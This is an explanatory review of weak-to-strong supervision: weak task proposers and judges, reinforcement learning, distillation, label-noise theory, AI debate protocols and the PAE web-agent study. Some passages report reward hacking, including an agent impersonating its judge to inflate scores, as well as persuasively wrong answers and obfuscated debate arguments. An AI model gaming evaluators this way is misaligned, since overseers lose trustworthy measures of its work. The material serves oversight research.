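# Can a weaker AI model improve a stronger one? Evidence on weak task proposers and evaluators

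## Task proposers, evaluators and agents, and what "weaker" means

Developers often use one language model to train another. The supervising model can write practice tasks, mark the attempts, or supply worked answers for the other model to copy. The supervisor is normally the more capable model. This seems almost necessary when it supplies worked answers, since a model that copies bad answers learns to give bad answers. But a model may be far better at writing and marking tasks than at solving them.

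Online shopping is a simple example of a task that is easier to check than to do. To put a particular kettle in the cart, a model has to find the search box, pick the right product out of several lookalikes and press the right button, and one wrong click can make the attempt fail. To check the result, a model only has to see whether the final screenshot shows the kettle in the cart. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Proposer-Agent-Evaluator (PAE)*, built a training method on this asymmetry and found that a web agent improved even when its supervisor was much worse than it was at using the web. The gain could have come from the supervisor's verdicts, from something the agent copied, or from skills the agent already had.

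The *agent* is the model being trained, even if it only answers questions; many papers call it the policy, the solver or the student. A *task proposer* writes the tasks the agent practises on. An *evaluator*, or judge, scores the agent's attempts without seeing the correct answer. *Supervisor* covers both task proposers and evaluators, along with any model that supplies labels, solutions or critiques.

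### The training loop

The proposer first writes a task. Zhou and colleagues prompt it with the website's name, which is enough for a site as familiar as Amazon, or with screenshots from a person's visit when the site is obscure. Without this context, it might propose tasks the site does not allow, such as reading other users' protected information. The agent then has at most ten steps to complete the task. At each step, it receives a screenshot with every link and button numbered, writes out some reasoning, and clicks, types or scrolls. The evaluator receives the last three screenshots and the agent's final answer, and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. Training then updates the agent's weights to make attempts like the successful ones more likely, and the updated agent attempts more tasks. The proposer and evaluator stay fixed throughout.

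In this loop, the proposed tasks stand in for what real users would ask, and the evaluator's opinion for whether those users would be satisfied. The loop has no *ground-truth reward*, which would come from a known answer or a test that a program can run.

Learning from scores on one's own attempts is *reinforcement learning* (RL). Zhou and colleagues use about the simplest version there is, *filtered behaviour cloning*: throw away every attempt that scored 0, and train the agent to reproduce its own thoughts and actions from the attempts that scored 1. If $r_i$ is the score of attempt $i$, and $\pi_\theta(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t})$ is the probability the agent gives to the action it took at step $t$, the update lowers

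$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i r_i \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t}).$$

Other methods also learn from failures. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), now a common choice, has the agent attempt the same task several times and compares the scores. Suppose the judge accepts two attempts out of eight. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so after standardising, each accepted attempt gets a weight of about +1.7 and each rejected one about −0.6. The update makes the accepted attempts more likely and the rejected ones less likely. If the judge gives all eight the same score, the agent learns nothing from the group.

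Both methods therefore need the agent to succeed sometimes. The usual measure is *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. An agent with an independent 10% chance on each attempt has a pass@1 of 10% and a pass@8 of 57%, so most groups of eight contain a correct attempt to reinforce. An agent with no chance of success produces no correct attempts to learn from, however good the evaluator is.

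A fallible evaluator creates a different problem, *reward hacking*, in which the agent raises its score by exploiting the evaluator's errors instead of doing the task better. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), an agent learned to insert commentary into its maths solutions that impersonated the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Judging by the reward alone, training would have seemed to be going well. The researchers could detect the problem only because they had held back the correct answers to measure accuracy.

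### Learning from a teacher

In *distillation*, the more familiar way for one model to improve another, the agent learns to reproduce the supervisor's outputs. In the simplest form, a teacher writes solutions and the agent trains on them. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this is behaviour cloning. The loss can be the same as in filtered behaviour cloning, but the teacher writes all the text, whereas in the web-agent loop the agent writes it and the evaluator only decides which attempts to keep.

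Training on a teacher's texts has a known weakness. The agent sees only the situations the teacher gets into, and once it makes a mistake the teacher would never make, it is somewhere its training did not cover. *On-policy distillation* deals with this by letting the agent write and having the teacher score each token, the word or piece of a word that a model produces at each step. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, give a common form of the score:

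$$r_t = \log \frac{p_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the token the agent wrote, $y_{<t}$ is everything it had written before, and $p_T$ and $p_\theta$ are the teacher's and the agent's probabilities. If the agent gave a token a 50% chance and the teacher gives it 5%, the score is log 0.1, or about −2.3, and the update makes the agent less likely to write that token.

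Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), a technical post from an AI company, compares the three methods to ways of learning chess. RL is like playing whole games and learning only who won. Distillation on the teacher's texts is like watching a grandmaster play from positions a novice rarely reaches. On-policy distillation is like having each of your own moves graded. The post also gives an example that shows how a teacher's scores differ from a judge's verdict. A small model treats a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic and answers wrongly because it doesn't account for the ice melting. The teacher's scores penalise the phrases where the reasoning went wrong but not the final answer, because the teacher rates that answer as likely given the text before it. An accurate judge would have given the whole attempt a 0 without indicating where it failed.

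On-policy distillation has a drawback when the supervisor is weak, because the agent gets a perfect score by behaving exactly like the teacher. The method therefore normally presupposes a teacher at least as capable as the agent, as Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*. Training on a judge's verdicts doesn't make the judge's own behavior the target.

### What passes through each channel

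How much information a supervisor can pass on depends on the form of its feedback. A yes/no verdict carries at most one bit, and often less. *STRIDE* (2026) states formally that the information a reward gives about the correct reasoning cannot exceed the reward's entropy. For a yes/no verdict, that entropy is one bit if the judge accepts half of all attempts and about 0.47 bits if it accepts one in ten.

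Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* calculates this for a whole training run. About 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts each give at most 320,000 bits, or about 40 kilobytes. When attempts are thousands of tokens long, the post estimates that a model absorbs roughly a thousand times less information per token from RL than from supervised learning.

Token probabilities carry far more information, because they show the teacher's preferences at every word. Song and Zheng note that a score on only the token the agent wrote can mark it as a poor choice without revealing a better one, while the teacher's full distribution ranks every alternative. Training on single-token scores can still be fast. Thinking Machines trained an 8-billion-parameter model on maths with RL, then used that model as the teacher for a fresh copy of the original. The copy caught up with its teacher in under 10 update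 steps, while RL had needed 70.

One bit per attempt can still do a lot. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* reports that RL outperformed distillation even though RL gives the model less information. The essay *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) offers an openly speculative explanation. RL provides few bits, but all of them concern success at the task, whereas most of what a model learns by predicting every word has little to do with success. By the same reasoning, RL can only change a model a little, so it works best on a model that already partly knows what to do.

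A narrow channel can also transmit more than judgements about quality. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), a neutral model wrote lists of numbers, and a judge prompted to love a certain animal chose between them. Training the neutral model on those choices, at one bit per comparison, shifted it towards the animal, though not consistently across animals and methods. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) found the same kind of transfer under GRPO in 17 of the 46 usable combinations of model, judge and text type.

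These effects are small, and both judges used the probabilities they assigned to the text instead of giving an ordinary verdict. Kim and Choi's rewards were therefore graded scores, much closer to a teacher's token scores than to a 1 or a 0. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family. The transfer is a reason to be somewhat careful with evaluators built from the agent's own base model, but it is a weak explanation for large gains in skill.

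### Four senses of "weaker"

A paper that calls a supervisor weaker may mean that it has fewer parameters, that it succeeds less often at the task, that it judges attempts less accurately, or that it is an older or less trained model. These often go together, which makes it easy to slide from one to another. An invented example shows how far they can come apart:

| Model | Parameters | Released | Completes the shopping task | Judges attempts correctly |
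|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 30 billion | 2026 | 40% | 75% |
| Model B | 8 billion | 2026 | 15% | 90% |
| Model C | 70 billion | 2024 | 30% | 70% |
| Model D | 4 billion | 2026 | 55% | 65% |

Each of the other three models is weaker than the agent in some sense. Model B is smaller and very bad at shopping, but it would make the best evaluator. Model D is the smallest and the worst judge, but the agent would benefit from copying it. Model C is more than twice the agent's size but worse on every other measure. "A weaker model improved a stronger one" could describe training the agent with any of them, but "weaker" would mean something different in each case.

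Real experiments have the same problem. The supervisor that did so badly on the web in Zhou and colleagues' experiment had the same nominal size as the agent, 7 billion parameters. In one of Yu and colleagues' settings, the teacher is smaller than the agent (4 billion parameters against 8 billion) but better at maths. It has been through RL on maths and averages 48.8% on four competition benchmarks, while the agent averages 17.0%. Kenton and colleagues chose a smaller model as judge, and it solved 66.7% of their held-out problems itself. The agent began slightly below that level and soon overtook it, so the judge became the weaker of the two at the task only during training.

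A model's age also doesn't reliably indicate whether it is weaker. When Thinking Machines trained a model further on a company's internal documents, its score on questions about them rose from 18% to 36%, but its score for following instructions fell from 85% to 79%. Using the older version, from before this training, as a teacher then raised the newer version's instruction-following score to 83%.

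A judge's accuracy can be misleading. If an agent fails nine times in ten, a judge that rejects every attempt is right 90% of the time but useless for training. The kind of error matters more, above all the *false positive rate*, the share of wrong attempts that the judge accepts.

### Judgement, imitation and elicitation

When an agent does improve under a weaker supervisor, there are three candidate explanations.

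*Judgement* means the supervisor helped by selecting among the agent's own attempts, telling good ones from bad often enough for the agent to learn. If this explains the gain, the gain should shrink as the supervisor's verdicts get less accurate and vanish when they are random.

*Imitation* means that the agent learned to reproduce the supervisor's outputs or token probabilities. The agent should improve this way only if those contain something useful for it to learn, and an agent that copies them faithfully performs about as well as the supervisor.

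*Elicitation* means that training brought out what the agent could already do. For example, the agent may have learned to finish its answers in the required format, or to use its most common approach more consistently. Such gains could occur even if the evaluator's verdicts were random. One common form is *sharpening*, in which the agent's attempts concentrate on the answers it already favoured. Average accuracy then rises, but pass@k for large $k$ does not, because the agent has not become able to solve any new problems.

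In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained strong models on weaker models' labels. They hoped this would elicit knowledge the strong models already had. A strong model might simply learn the flaws in the labels, but if it already represents the task well, the labels only have to get it to use that knowledge.

Test scores alone will not show which explanation is right. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) observes that a model with a hidden ability and a model without it can start from the same score and both improve with more data. It also shows that a single example can remove many bits of uncertainty about the underlying rule, so counting bits doesn't settle the question either. Telling the explanations apart takes experiments that change only the training signal.

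### Performance gap recovered

Burns and colleagues also introduced the usual measure of success, *performance gap recovered* (PGR). It uses three scores: the weak supervisor's, the agent's after training under that supervisor, and the agent's after training on the ground truth, which serves as the ceiling.

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{agent after weak supervision} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

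If the supervisor scores 60%, the agent scores 72% under its supervision, and the agent would have scored 80% with ground-truth training, the PGR is 12/20, or 60%.

The formula doesn't account for the agent's score before training. If the agent had already scored 70%, its PGR would have been 50% with no supervision, and the weak supervisor would have added only 2 points out of a possible 10. When an agent starts out better than its supervisor, it can reach a respectable PGR with very little help from the supervisor, so the score before training should be reported with the PGR.

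Papers also measure the gap from different baselines. Kenton and colleagues report that adding a critic to argue against the agent's solutions recovered 45% of the gap. Their baseline is the agent's best accuracy with the judge alone, 72.6%. The agent reached 74.7% with the critic and 77.3% with ground-truth rewards. Burns and colleagues' definition uses the judge's own accuracy, 66.7%, as the baseline, which gives a PGR of about 76% for the same result.

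## Theory: how a weak judge or labeller can improve a stronger learner

### The arithmetic of selection

A judge that makes many mistakes can still improve an agent, as long as it accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. Suppose the agent answers a problem correctly with probability $p$, and the judge accepts right answers at rate $a$ and wrong ones at rate $b$, its false positive rate. A share $pa$ of all attempts are right and accepted, and a share $(1-p)b$ are wrong and accepted. If training keeps only the accepted attempts, the share of right answers among them is

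$$p' = \frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b}.$$

The formula is simpler in terms of odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{a}{b}.$$

Each round of selection multiplies the odds of a right answer by $a/b$. If an agent is right 30% of the time and a judge accepts 80% of right answers ($a$) and 40% of wrong ones ($b$), then $a/b = 2$. Out of 100 attempts, the judge keeps 24 of the 30 right ones and 28 of the 70 wrong ones, so 46% of the kept attempts are right. If the agent learns after each round to answer the way the kept attempts do, two more rounds raise its accuracy to 63% and then 77%.

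This judge doubles the odds of a correct answer, even though only 66% of its first-round judgments are correct, fewer than the 70% it would get right by rejecting everything.

The judge's own ability to solve the problem isn't in the formula, so it can matter only through $a$ and $b$. A judge that looks for a kettle in a screenshot of the cart hardly needs that ability. A judge that works out its own answer and accepts whatever matches does need it, but can help even if it solves few problems. If such a judge solves only 20% of problems, and gives the same wrong answer as the agent 5% of the time when both are wrong, it accepts 20% of right answers and 4% of wrong ones. It rejects most of the agent's right answers, but the ratio of right to wrong is five times higher among the answers it keeps than among all the agent's answers. On yes/no questions, however, two wrong answers always match,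 so the same judge would accept 20% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones, and would make the agent worse.

The condition $a > b$ also decides the outcome in GRPO, the method that compares several attempts at the same task. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, modelled how the share of wrong answers, $w$, changes during training:

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{a-b}{\sigma}\,w^2(1-w)^2,$$

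where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the verdicts. If $a$ exceeds $b$, wrong answers die out. If the two are equal, the agent drifts, and if $b$ is larger, right answers die out. A noisier judge makes learning slower but doesn't change where it ends up. To check this, Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python while corrupting its rewards at random. Its accuracy on held-out problems rose when $a - b$ was positive and fell when it was negative.

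The coding runs in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) show a similar tolerance for random errors. The best score a model reached during training was 0.892 when the verifier was wrong 5% of the time in both directions, and 0.851 when it was wrong 40% of the time. At 50%, when the verdicts were coin flips, the best score was 0.781, which is a better baseline than zero for measuring what the verdicts contributed. Most of these are single runs scored at their best checkpoint, so small differences mean little.

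### When selection fails

These experiments added errors at random, but a real judge's errors follow patterns. For instance, a judge may accept any answer that sounds confident, and training then favours confident answers whether or not they are right.

The worked example shows how much this matters. Suppose the judge's 40% false positive rate is an average over two kinds of wrong answer. Out of 100 attempts, 50 are plainly wrong, and the judge accepts 20% of those. Another 20 are persuasively wrong, and it accepts 90% of those. It still accepts 80% of right answers. The judge never changes, but the agent's mix of answers does:

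| Rounds of training | Right answers | Persuasive wrong answers | False positive rate | Attempts accepted | Right answers if $b$ had stayed at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 20% | 40% | 52% | 30% |
| 1 | 46% | 35% | 65% | 72% | 46% |
| 2 | 51% | 43% | 82% | 81% | 63% |
| 3 | 51% | 48% | 88% | 84% | 77% |
| 4 | 48% | 51% | 90% | 85% | 87% |

The first round goes exactly as the simple formula predicts. After the second, the judge accepts wrong answers more often than right ones, and further training makes the agent worse. By the eleventh round the agent is right 29% of the time, less often than when it started. The acceptance rate rises throughout, and a developer without the true answers can see only that rate. Kenton and colleagues found this pattern in their reward-hacking agent, and other experiments have measured the rise in the false positive rate directly.

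Averaging over problems can hide a different failure, in which the judge makes the agent worse at some of them. Suppose that on four fifths of problems the judge accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, but on the remaining fifth its criteria are wrong, and it accepts 30% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. Its overall rates, 70% and 36%, look good. After three rounds, an agent that starts with 30% accuracy on all problems reaches 89% on the first group but falls to 5% on the second. With more rounds, its average accuracy approaches but never exceeds 80%. Collecting more verdicts doesn't help, because the judge makes the same mistake each time.

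The formula also assumes that training on the kept answers makes the agent exactly as accurate as they are.

### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, replaced that assumption with an error term, and gave the benefit of selection a name and a definition. Let $J(f)$ be the average true score of an agent $f$, and let $f[w_g]$ be the agent's answers after reweighting by the scores of a judge $g$. With a yes/no judge, $f[w_g]$ is simply the kept answers. The *generation-verification gap* is

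$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J(f[w_g]) - J(f).$$

For one problem with a yes/no judge, this works out as

$$p' - p = \frac{p(1-p)(a-b)}{pa+(1-p)b},$$

which is 16 percentage points in the first round of the worked example. The gap is zero if the agent is always right or always wrong, since there is then nothing to choose between, and it is zero if $a = b$.

If training brings the agent's score to within $\varepsilon$ of the score of the kept answers, then

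$$J(f_{\text{new}}) - J(f_{\text{old}}) \ge \text{gap}(f_{\text{old}}, g) - \varepsilon.$$

Song and colleagues also show that the gap is positive if, on every problem, the judge's weights correlate positively with the true scores of the agent's answers. For a yes/no judge, this means $a > b$ on every problem. Because the condition depends on both models, a judge that works well for one agent may be useless for a better one.

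Their measurements suggest that this happens. They sampled 128 answers per problem from models of several sizes and had models of other sizes judge them. For a given agent, the gap grew with the judge's capacity, measured by its pre-training compute. For a given judge, the gap shrank as the agent got stronger, which they attribute to a stronger agent's errors being harder to spot. When a smaller model judged a larger one, a positive gap was possible but not assured. This is a serious reason for caution in applying the selection formula to very capable agents, because $b$ is likely to be higher for them even before training begins.

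Models do not always show a gap even on tasks that are, in principle, easier to check than to solve. Sudoku is a standard example of such a task, yet when Qwen-2 models judged their own attempts at 4-by-4 puzzles, the gap was close to zero for the three smaller models, which had up to 7 billion parameters. The 72-billion-parameter model solved only 9% of puzzles, but using its own judgements to filter its attempts raised that by 17 percentage points. Song and colleagues suspect that the smaller models could not reason well enough to do even this easy check. On trivia questions, where recognising the right answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it, every model's gap was below one percentage point.

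Repeating the process brought quickly diminishing returns. For models of 7 to 72 billion parameters judging their own answers, the gap on school maths problems fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. For the 7-billion-parameter model, pass@k rose for small $k$ and fell for large $k$. Song and colleagues suggest this is probably because the model rejects correct answers that it rarely gives, and so converges on wrong ones. That would be the problem-by-problem failure described above.

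They also found a gain that selection could not explain. After one round, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models scored higher than the answers kept for their training, because they had learned to use the required format more reliably. This gain is elicitation, and comparing the trained agent's score with that of the kept answers is an easy way to detect it.

### Learning from weak labels

Selection applies only to the agent's own attempts. When the agent instead learns to predict a weak supervisor's labels, as in Burns and colleagues' experiments, it can outperform the supervisor only if something stops it from copying the supervisor's mistakes.

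Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved this for tasks where the label is a number. Write $f^*$ for the true labels, $f_w$ for the weak supervisor's labels, and $f_{sw}$ for the agent's predictions after training on them. Let $d(f,g)$ be the average squared difference between two functions. Then

$$d(f_{sw}, f^*) \le d(f_w, f^*) - d(f_{sw}, f_w).$$

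The last term is the *misfit*, which is how much the agent still disagrees with the labels after training on them. If the supervisor's average squared error is 0.25 and the misfit is 0.10, the agent's error is at most 0.15.

For example, suppose the truth is a straight line and the agent can learn only straight lines. If the supervisor's labels vary evenly above and below the true line, the agent can't fit that variation and recovers the true line. If the labels lie on a line with the wrong slope, the agent fits them perfectly, so the misfit is zero and the agent reproduces the supervisor's whole error.

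The general proof is geometric. The functions the agent can learn form a convex set, meaning that any blend of two of them is also in the set. The truth lies inside the set, and the supervisor's labels usually lie outside. Training finds the point in the set nearest to the labels. The lines from that point to the labels and to the truth form an angle of at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from the labels to the truth is therefore at least the misfit (the squared distance from the labels to the trained agent) plus the agent's squared error.

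The theorem assumes squared error as the loss, a convex set that contains the truth, and an agent that finds the best possible fit. The set is convex when training changes only the last linear layer of a network, but generally not when it changes the whole network. A second theorem doesn't require the best possible fit or a set that contains the truth, but adds error terms that shrink as the agent's representation improves and the number of labels grows.

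The result is useful in practice because a developer can compute the misfit without any true labels. But a large misfit shows that the agent outperforms its supervisor only if the assumptions hold, since an agent that had learned nothing would also disagree with its labels. Like PGR, the bound does not depend on the agent's score before training, so an agent that started better than its supervisor could get worse without violating the bound.

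Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, later proved a similar relation for a broad family of losses that includes cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. They also weakened the convexity assumption by letting the student be a blend of $k$ models, which adds an error term that shrinks to zero as $k$ grows. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) gives an exact condition for a much narrower class of models, networks whose first layer is random and fixed. In two of the regimes it covers, the student beats its teacher if and only if the part of the target function above a certain level of complexity is negligible compared with the teacher's error.

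### Correcting labels and filling gaps

In Charikar and colleagues' account, the agent avoids the supervisor's errors because it can't represent them. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) gives a different explanation for classification, which is that copying the errors would make the agent do worse on other examples.

One example is a very crude supervisor for film reviews. It labels a review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative in the reverse case, and otherwise gives no label. A student that only counts words can reproduce this rule exactly, and learns nothing more. A student that treats paraphrases alike can do better. If it copies the wrong label on a negative review that contains "incredible", it will also tend to mislabel paraphrases of that review that contain "horrible". The supervisor labelled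 those correctly, so copying the error raises the student's training loss, and the easiest way to fit most of the labels is to get the sentiment right.

*Expansion* is the assumption that makes this precise. Take any large enough group of correctly labelled examples (strictly, any group made up of those that some possible student gets right and labels the same way as all their neighbours). If it makes up some share of all the correctly labelled examples, its neighbours must make up at least $c$ times that share of the wrongly labelled ones. Neighbours here are paraphrases. Let $\alpha$ be the share of wrong labels within a class, which must be below one half, and let $\rho$ be the share of examples whose neighbours don't all get the same label from the student. If the student also fits the labels reasonably well, its true error on labelled examples satisfies

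$$\text{true error} \le \text{disagreement with labels} + \alpha\left(1 - \tfrac{3}{2}c\right) + \frac{2\alpha}{1-2\alpha}\,\rho.$$

Lang and colleagues use the term *pseudolabel correction* for cases where the student is more accurate than its labels. A perfect student would disagree with the labels only where they are wrong, which is a share $\alpha$ of examples. If we ignore the last term, the bound for that student is $\alpha(2 - 1.5c)$, which is lower than the supervisor's error only if $c$ is above two thirds.

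In the film-review experiment, the estimated $c$ was 0.85 for negative reviews and 0.50 for positive ones. The supervisor mislabelled 11% of the negative reviews it covered, and the student mislabelled 4%. On positive reviews, the supervisor mislabelled 33% and the student 35%. These are the student's worst results from five runs, and they match the theory's prediction that the student would improve on the supervisor for negative reviews but not for positive ones. But this is one small experiment, and its method of measuring expansion is approximate.

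A second theorem covers *coverage expansion*, good performance on examples the supervisor left unlabelled. It assumes that groups of unlabelled examples have enough neighbours among both the correctly and the wrongly labelled ones. If $e$ is the student's disagreement with the labels, $\rho$ is now the share of unlabelled examples with inconsistent neighbours, and $q$ is the size below which groups need not expand, then

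$$\text{error on unlabelled examples} \le \left(1+\frac{\alpha}{1-2\alpha}\right)\rho + \max\left(q,\ \frac{e - c\alpha}{c(1-2\alpha)}\right).$$

With $c = 1$, the last fraction is zero when the student disagrees with the labels only as often as the labels are wrong. Knowledge of the labelled reviews then carries over almost completely to the unlabelled ones. Among reviews the rule couldn't label, the student misclassified 16% of the negative ones and 29% of the positive ones, compared with 50% for guessing. Lang and colleagues also extend both theorems to students that give most examples the same label as most of their neighbours, which is a more realistic requirement than perfect consistency.

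In both accounts, the supervisor gives only a rough indication of the task, and the agent uses its existing representation to correct the supervisor's errors. This is what Burns and colleagues meant by elicitation. The theory implies that the pattern of a supervisor's errors matters as much as their number, because scattered errors do little harm, while a simple, consistent mistake is as easy to learn as the truth. Experiments on weak labels have tested this.

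### Checking a stronger prover

A judge can also do better if another model turns the hard question into an easy one. Complexity theorists have studied this since the 1980s as *interactive proofs*, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful but untrusted prover. The verifier should accept true claims and, with high probability, reject false ones. In 1992, Adi Shamir proved that a verifier limited to polynomial time (a number of steps that grows as a power of the problem's size) can check any computation in PSPACE, the class of computations that need only a polynomial amount of memory but may take exponentially many steps.

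Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems by having two agents argue before a judge. A polynomial-time judge working alone can answer questions in P. It can answer questions in NP if one agent shows it a solution to check, and questions in PSPACE if two agents argue over many rounds and both play perfectly.

For example, suppose Alice claims to know how many primes there are below $2^{100}$, a number with 31 digits. The judge cannot count them, so Alice must also give the counts for the lower and upper halves of the range, and the judge checks that they add up to her total. If the total is false, at least one of these counts must be false too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and after 100 splits a single number remains. If Bob has picked a false count each time, Alice's claim about this number is also false, and the judge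 can show this by testing whether the number is prime. In all, the judge does about 100 additions and one primality test.

This protocol requires Bob to know which count is false, and working that out with available methods takes an astronomical amount of computation. The proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues present the complexity results as analogies. They base the practical case on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which they say has to be tested in each setting.

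Shamir's theorem applies to computations with a precise mathematical definition, and it fails when some steps depend on a black box, such as a person's opinion of whether a contract clause is fair. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) showed that a judge can still check such computations if two debaters compete. In the simplest protocol, one debater writes out every step of its work, the other points to a step it believes is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the work is. An honest debater needs little more computation than the task itself takes, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power.

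They also handle judgements on which people disagree. In their example, a model reviewing the research on caffeine and learning has to decide whether a certain study is flawed. It claims that three quarters of people would call the study flawed. If its opponent objects, human raters vote, and the model wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to three quarters. The number of votes needed grows with $K^2$, where $K$ measures how much a small change in individual judgements can change the final answer.

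However, the debater must write out an argument that a person could in principle check from start to finish. Splitting claims step by step, as in the primes example, avoids this requirement but allows *obfuscated arguments*. In these, a dishonest debater breaks an easy question into parts so hard that its opponent can't find the flawed one, even when both know that a flaw exists.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules to remove this advantage. Alice breaks her claim into parts, and Bob gives a probability for each. Alice must then pick a part and say whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. If neither of them can locate the flaw, Bob gives low probabilities, Alice can't show that they are unreasonable, and she loses. An honest Bob can win on average with about as much computation as Alice. An honest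 Alice is sure of winning only if her argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the parts don't overturn the conclusion. The protocol therefore rejects some correct arguments to guard against false ones. The 2026 revision corrects an error in the definition of stability in an earlier version of the main theorem.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object to relying on two equally able debaters, one of them truthful. They show that a single prover is enough if the final answer is robust, meaning that it stays the same when a small fraction of the human judgements change. Suppose changing the answer requires changing at least 5% of the judgements. To pass off a wrong answer, the prover must then falsify at least that many, and checking 60 at random will catch it about 95% of the time. The full protocol must also stop the prover from lying about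 which questions the computation asked. They cite a proof that no such protocol can work for every computation, because some answers depend on every judgement being right.

These results all assume that the judge gets the small final question right, or at least that its errors are limited in some known way. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras list the case of a judge that is wrong about some subset of questions as an open problem. The theorems also apply to debaters that play well, and don't establish whether training produces such debaters. For a weak judge used in training, the theory predicts that a good opponent should lower $b$, the rate at which the judge accepts wrong answers, more than it lowers $a$.

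### Training on verdicts and measuring with them

A judge good enough to train an agent may still be poor at measuring how good the agent is. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) asked how many true labels a judge can save when estimating a model's score. One can average many of the judge's verdicts, then correct the average using a small sample with true labels. The saving depends on the correlation $r$ between verdicts and true scores. At best, each true label is worth $1/(1-r^2)$ labels used without the judge.

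Their main theorem assumes that the judge's verdicts agree with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds at its task. In that case $r^2$ is at most one half, so the judge can at best double the effective number of true labels. For example, 500 true labels and a million verdicts can be no better than 1,000 true labels. In tests on a multiple-choice knowledge benchmark and a chatbot benchmark, the gain from yes/no verdicts was less than a doubling, except when leading models judged a much weaker one.

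The theorem applies to evaluation and does not limit training. In the first worked example, the judge's verdicts have a squared correlation of only 0.13 with the truth, so adding unlimited verdicts to 100 true labels gives an estimate about as precise as 116 true labels would. Yet under ideal conditions, training on the same verdicts raises the agent's accuracy from 30% to 77%. Training needs only $a > b$, whereas measuring the agent's accuracy requires the values of $a$ and $b$ for that agent, and finding those values takes true labels.

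Dorner and colleagues also show that a judge can misrank models that are more accurate than it is. Suppose a judge answers yes/no questions with 80% accuracy and marks other models by how often they agree with it. Two models are right wherever the judge is right, and also on some questions it gets wrong, giving them accuracies of 90% and 95%. Each question that a model gets right and the judge gets wrong counts against the model. The first model therefore agrees with the judge on 90% of questions and the second on only 85%, so the better model gets the lower mark. Rewarding an agent for agreeing with the judge would pull its accuracy back towards the judge's 80%.

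The limit doesn't apply where judging is much easier than doing, as with the screenshot of a shopping cart, because the judge can then be right more often than the agent succeeds. But an agent that keeps improving may eventually succeed more often than its judge is right. If the judge's false positive rate also changes, earlier estimates of $a$ and $b$ no longer hold, and the developer needs new true labels to detect this.

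## Web agents trained with a weaker proposer and evaluator

The claim that a weaker model can supervise a stronger web agent comes from PAE, which Zhou and colleagues published in December 2024. PAE's strongest agent completed 33.0% of tasks on a benchmark where Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a commercial model of the time, completed 50.5%. *Self-Guided Hierarchical Exploration for Generalist Foundation Model Web Agents* (Yang, 2025) later reported a training method that outperformed earlier ones on the same benchmarks. PAE is still relevant here because Zhou and colleagues reported results for the same agent trained under three supervisors of very different ability.

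### Demonstrations, tasks and verdicts

The agent was the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVa-1.6, an open model that reads images as well as text. At first it could not complete any task on either test benchmark, so RL would have had no successes to reinforce. Zhou and colleagues therefore began with distillation. They had Claude 3 Sonnet attempt tasks on 85 websites and trained the agent to copy all 11,220 attempts, although Claude judged only 25% of them successful. For one benchmark, they added 3,000 Claude attempts from each of the three websites used in the test.

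The proposer next wrote practice tasks, 25 at a time, for a total of 100,000 for the live websites and 30,000 for the self-hosted ones. Its instructions were to write tasks that a person could always complete, that took a minimum of three to seven steps, and whose success anyone could judge from the last three screenshots and the agent's answer. The last requirement makes the evaluator's job easier by steering the proposer away from tasks whose outcome is hard to see.

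A proposer that knows only a website's name sometimes proposes impossible tasks, such as finding film showtimes on OpenStreetMap. Giving it screenshots from the researchers' visits to the sites raised the trained agent's success rate on the map site from 19.5% to 21.7%, but made little difference on two sites with simpler test tasks. Impossible tasks waste attempts but do no other harm if the evaluator rejects every attempt at them.

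The evaluator's prompt included a warning that the agent was likely to make up answers. The evaluator had instructions to reject any claim that the screenshots did not support, and any result that was merely similar to the one requested.

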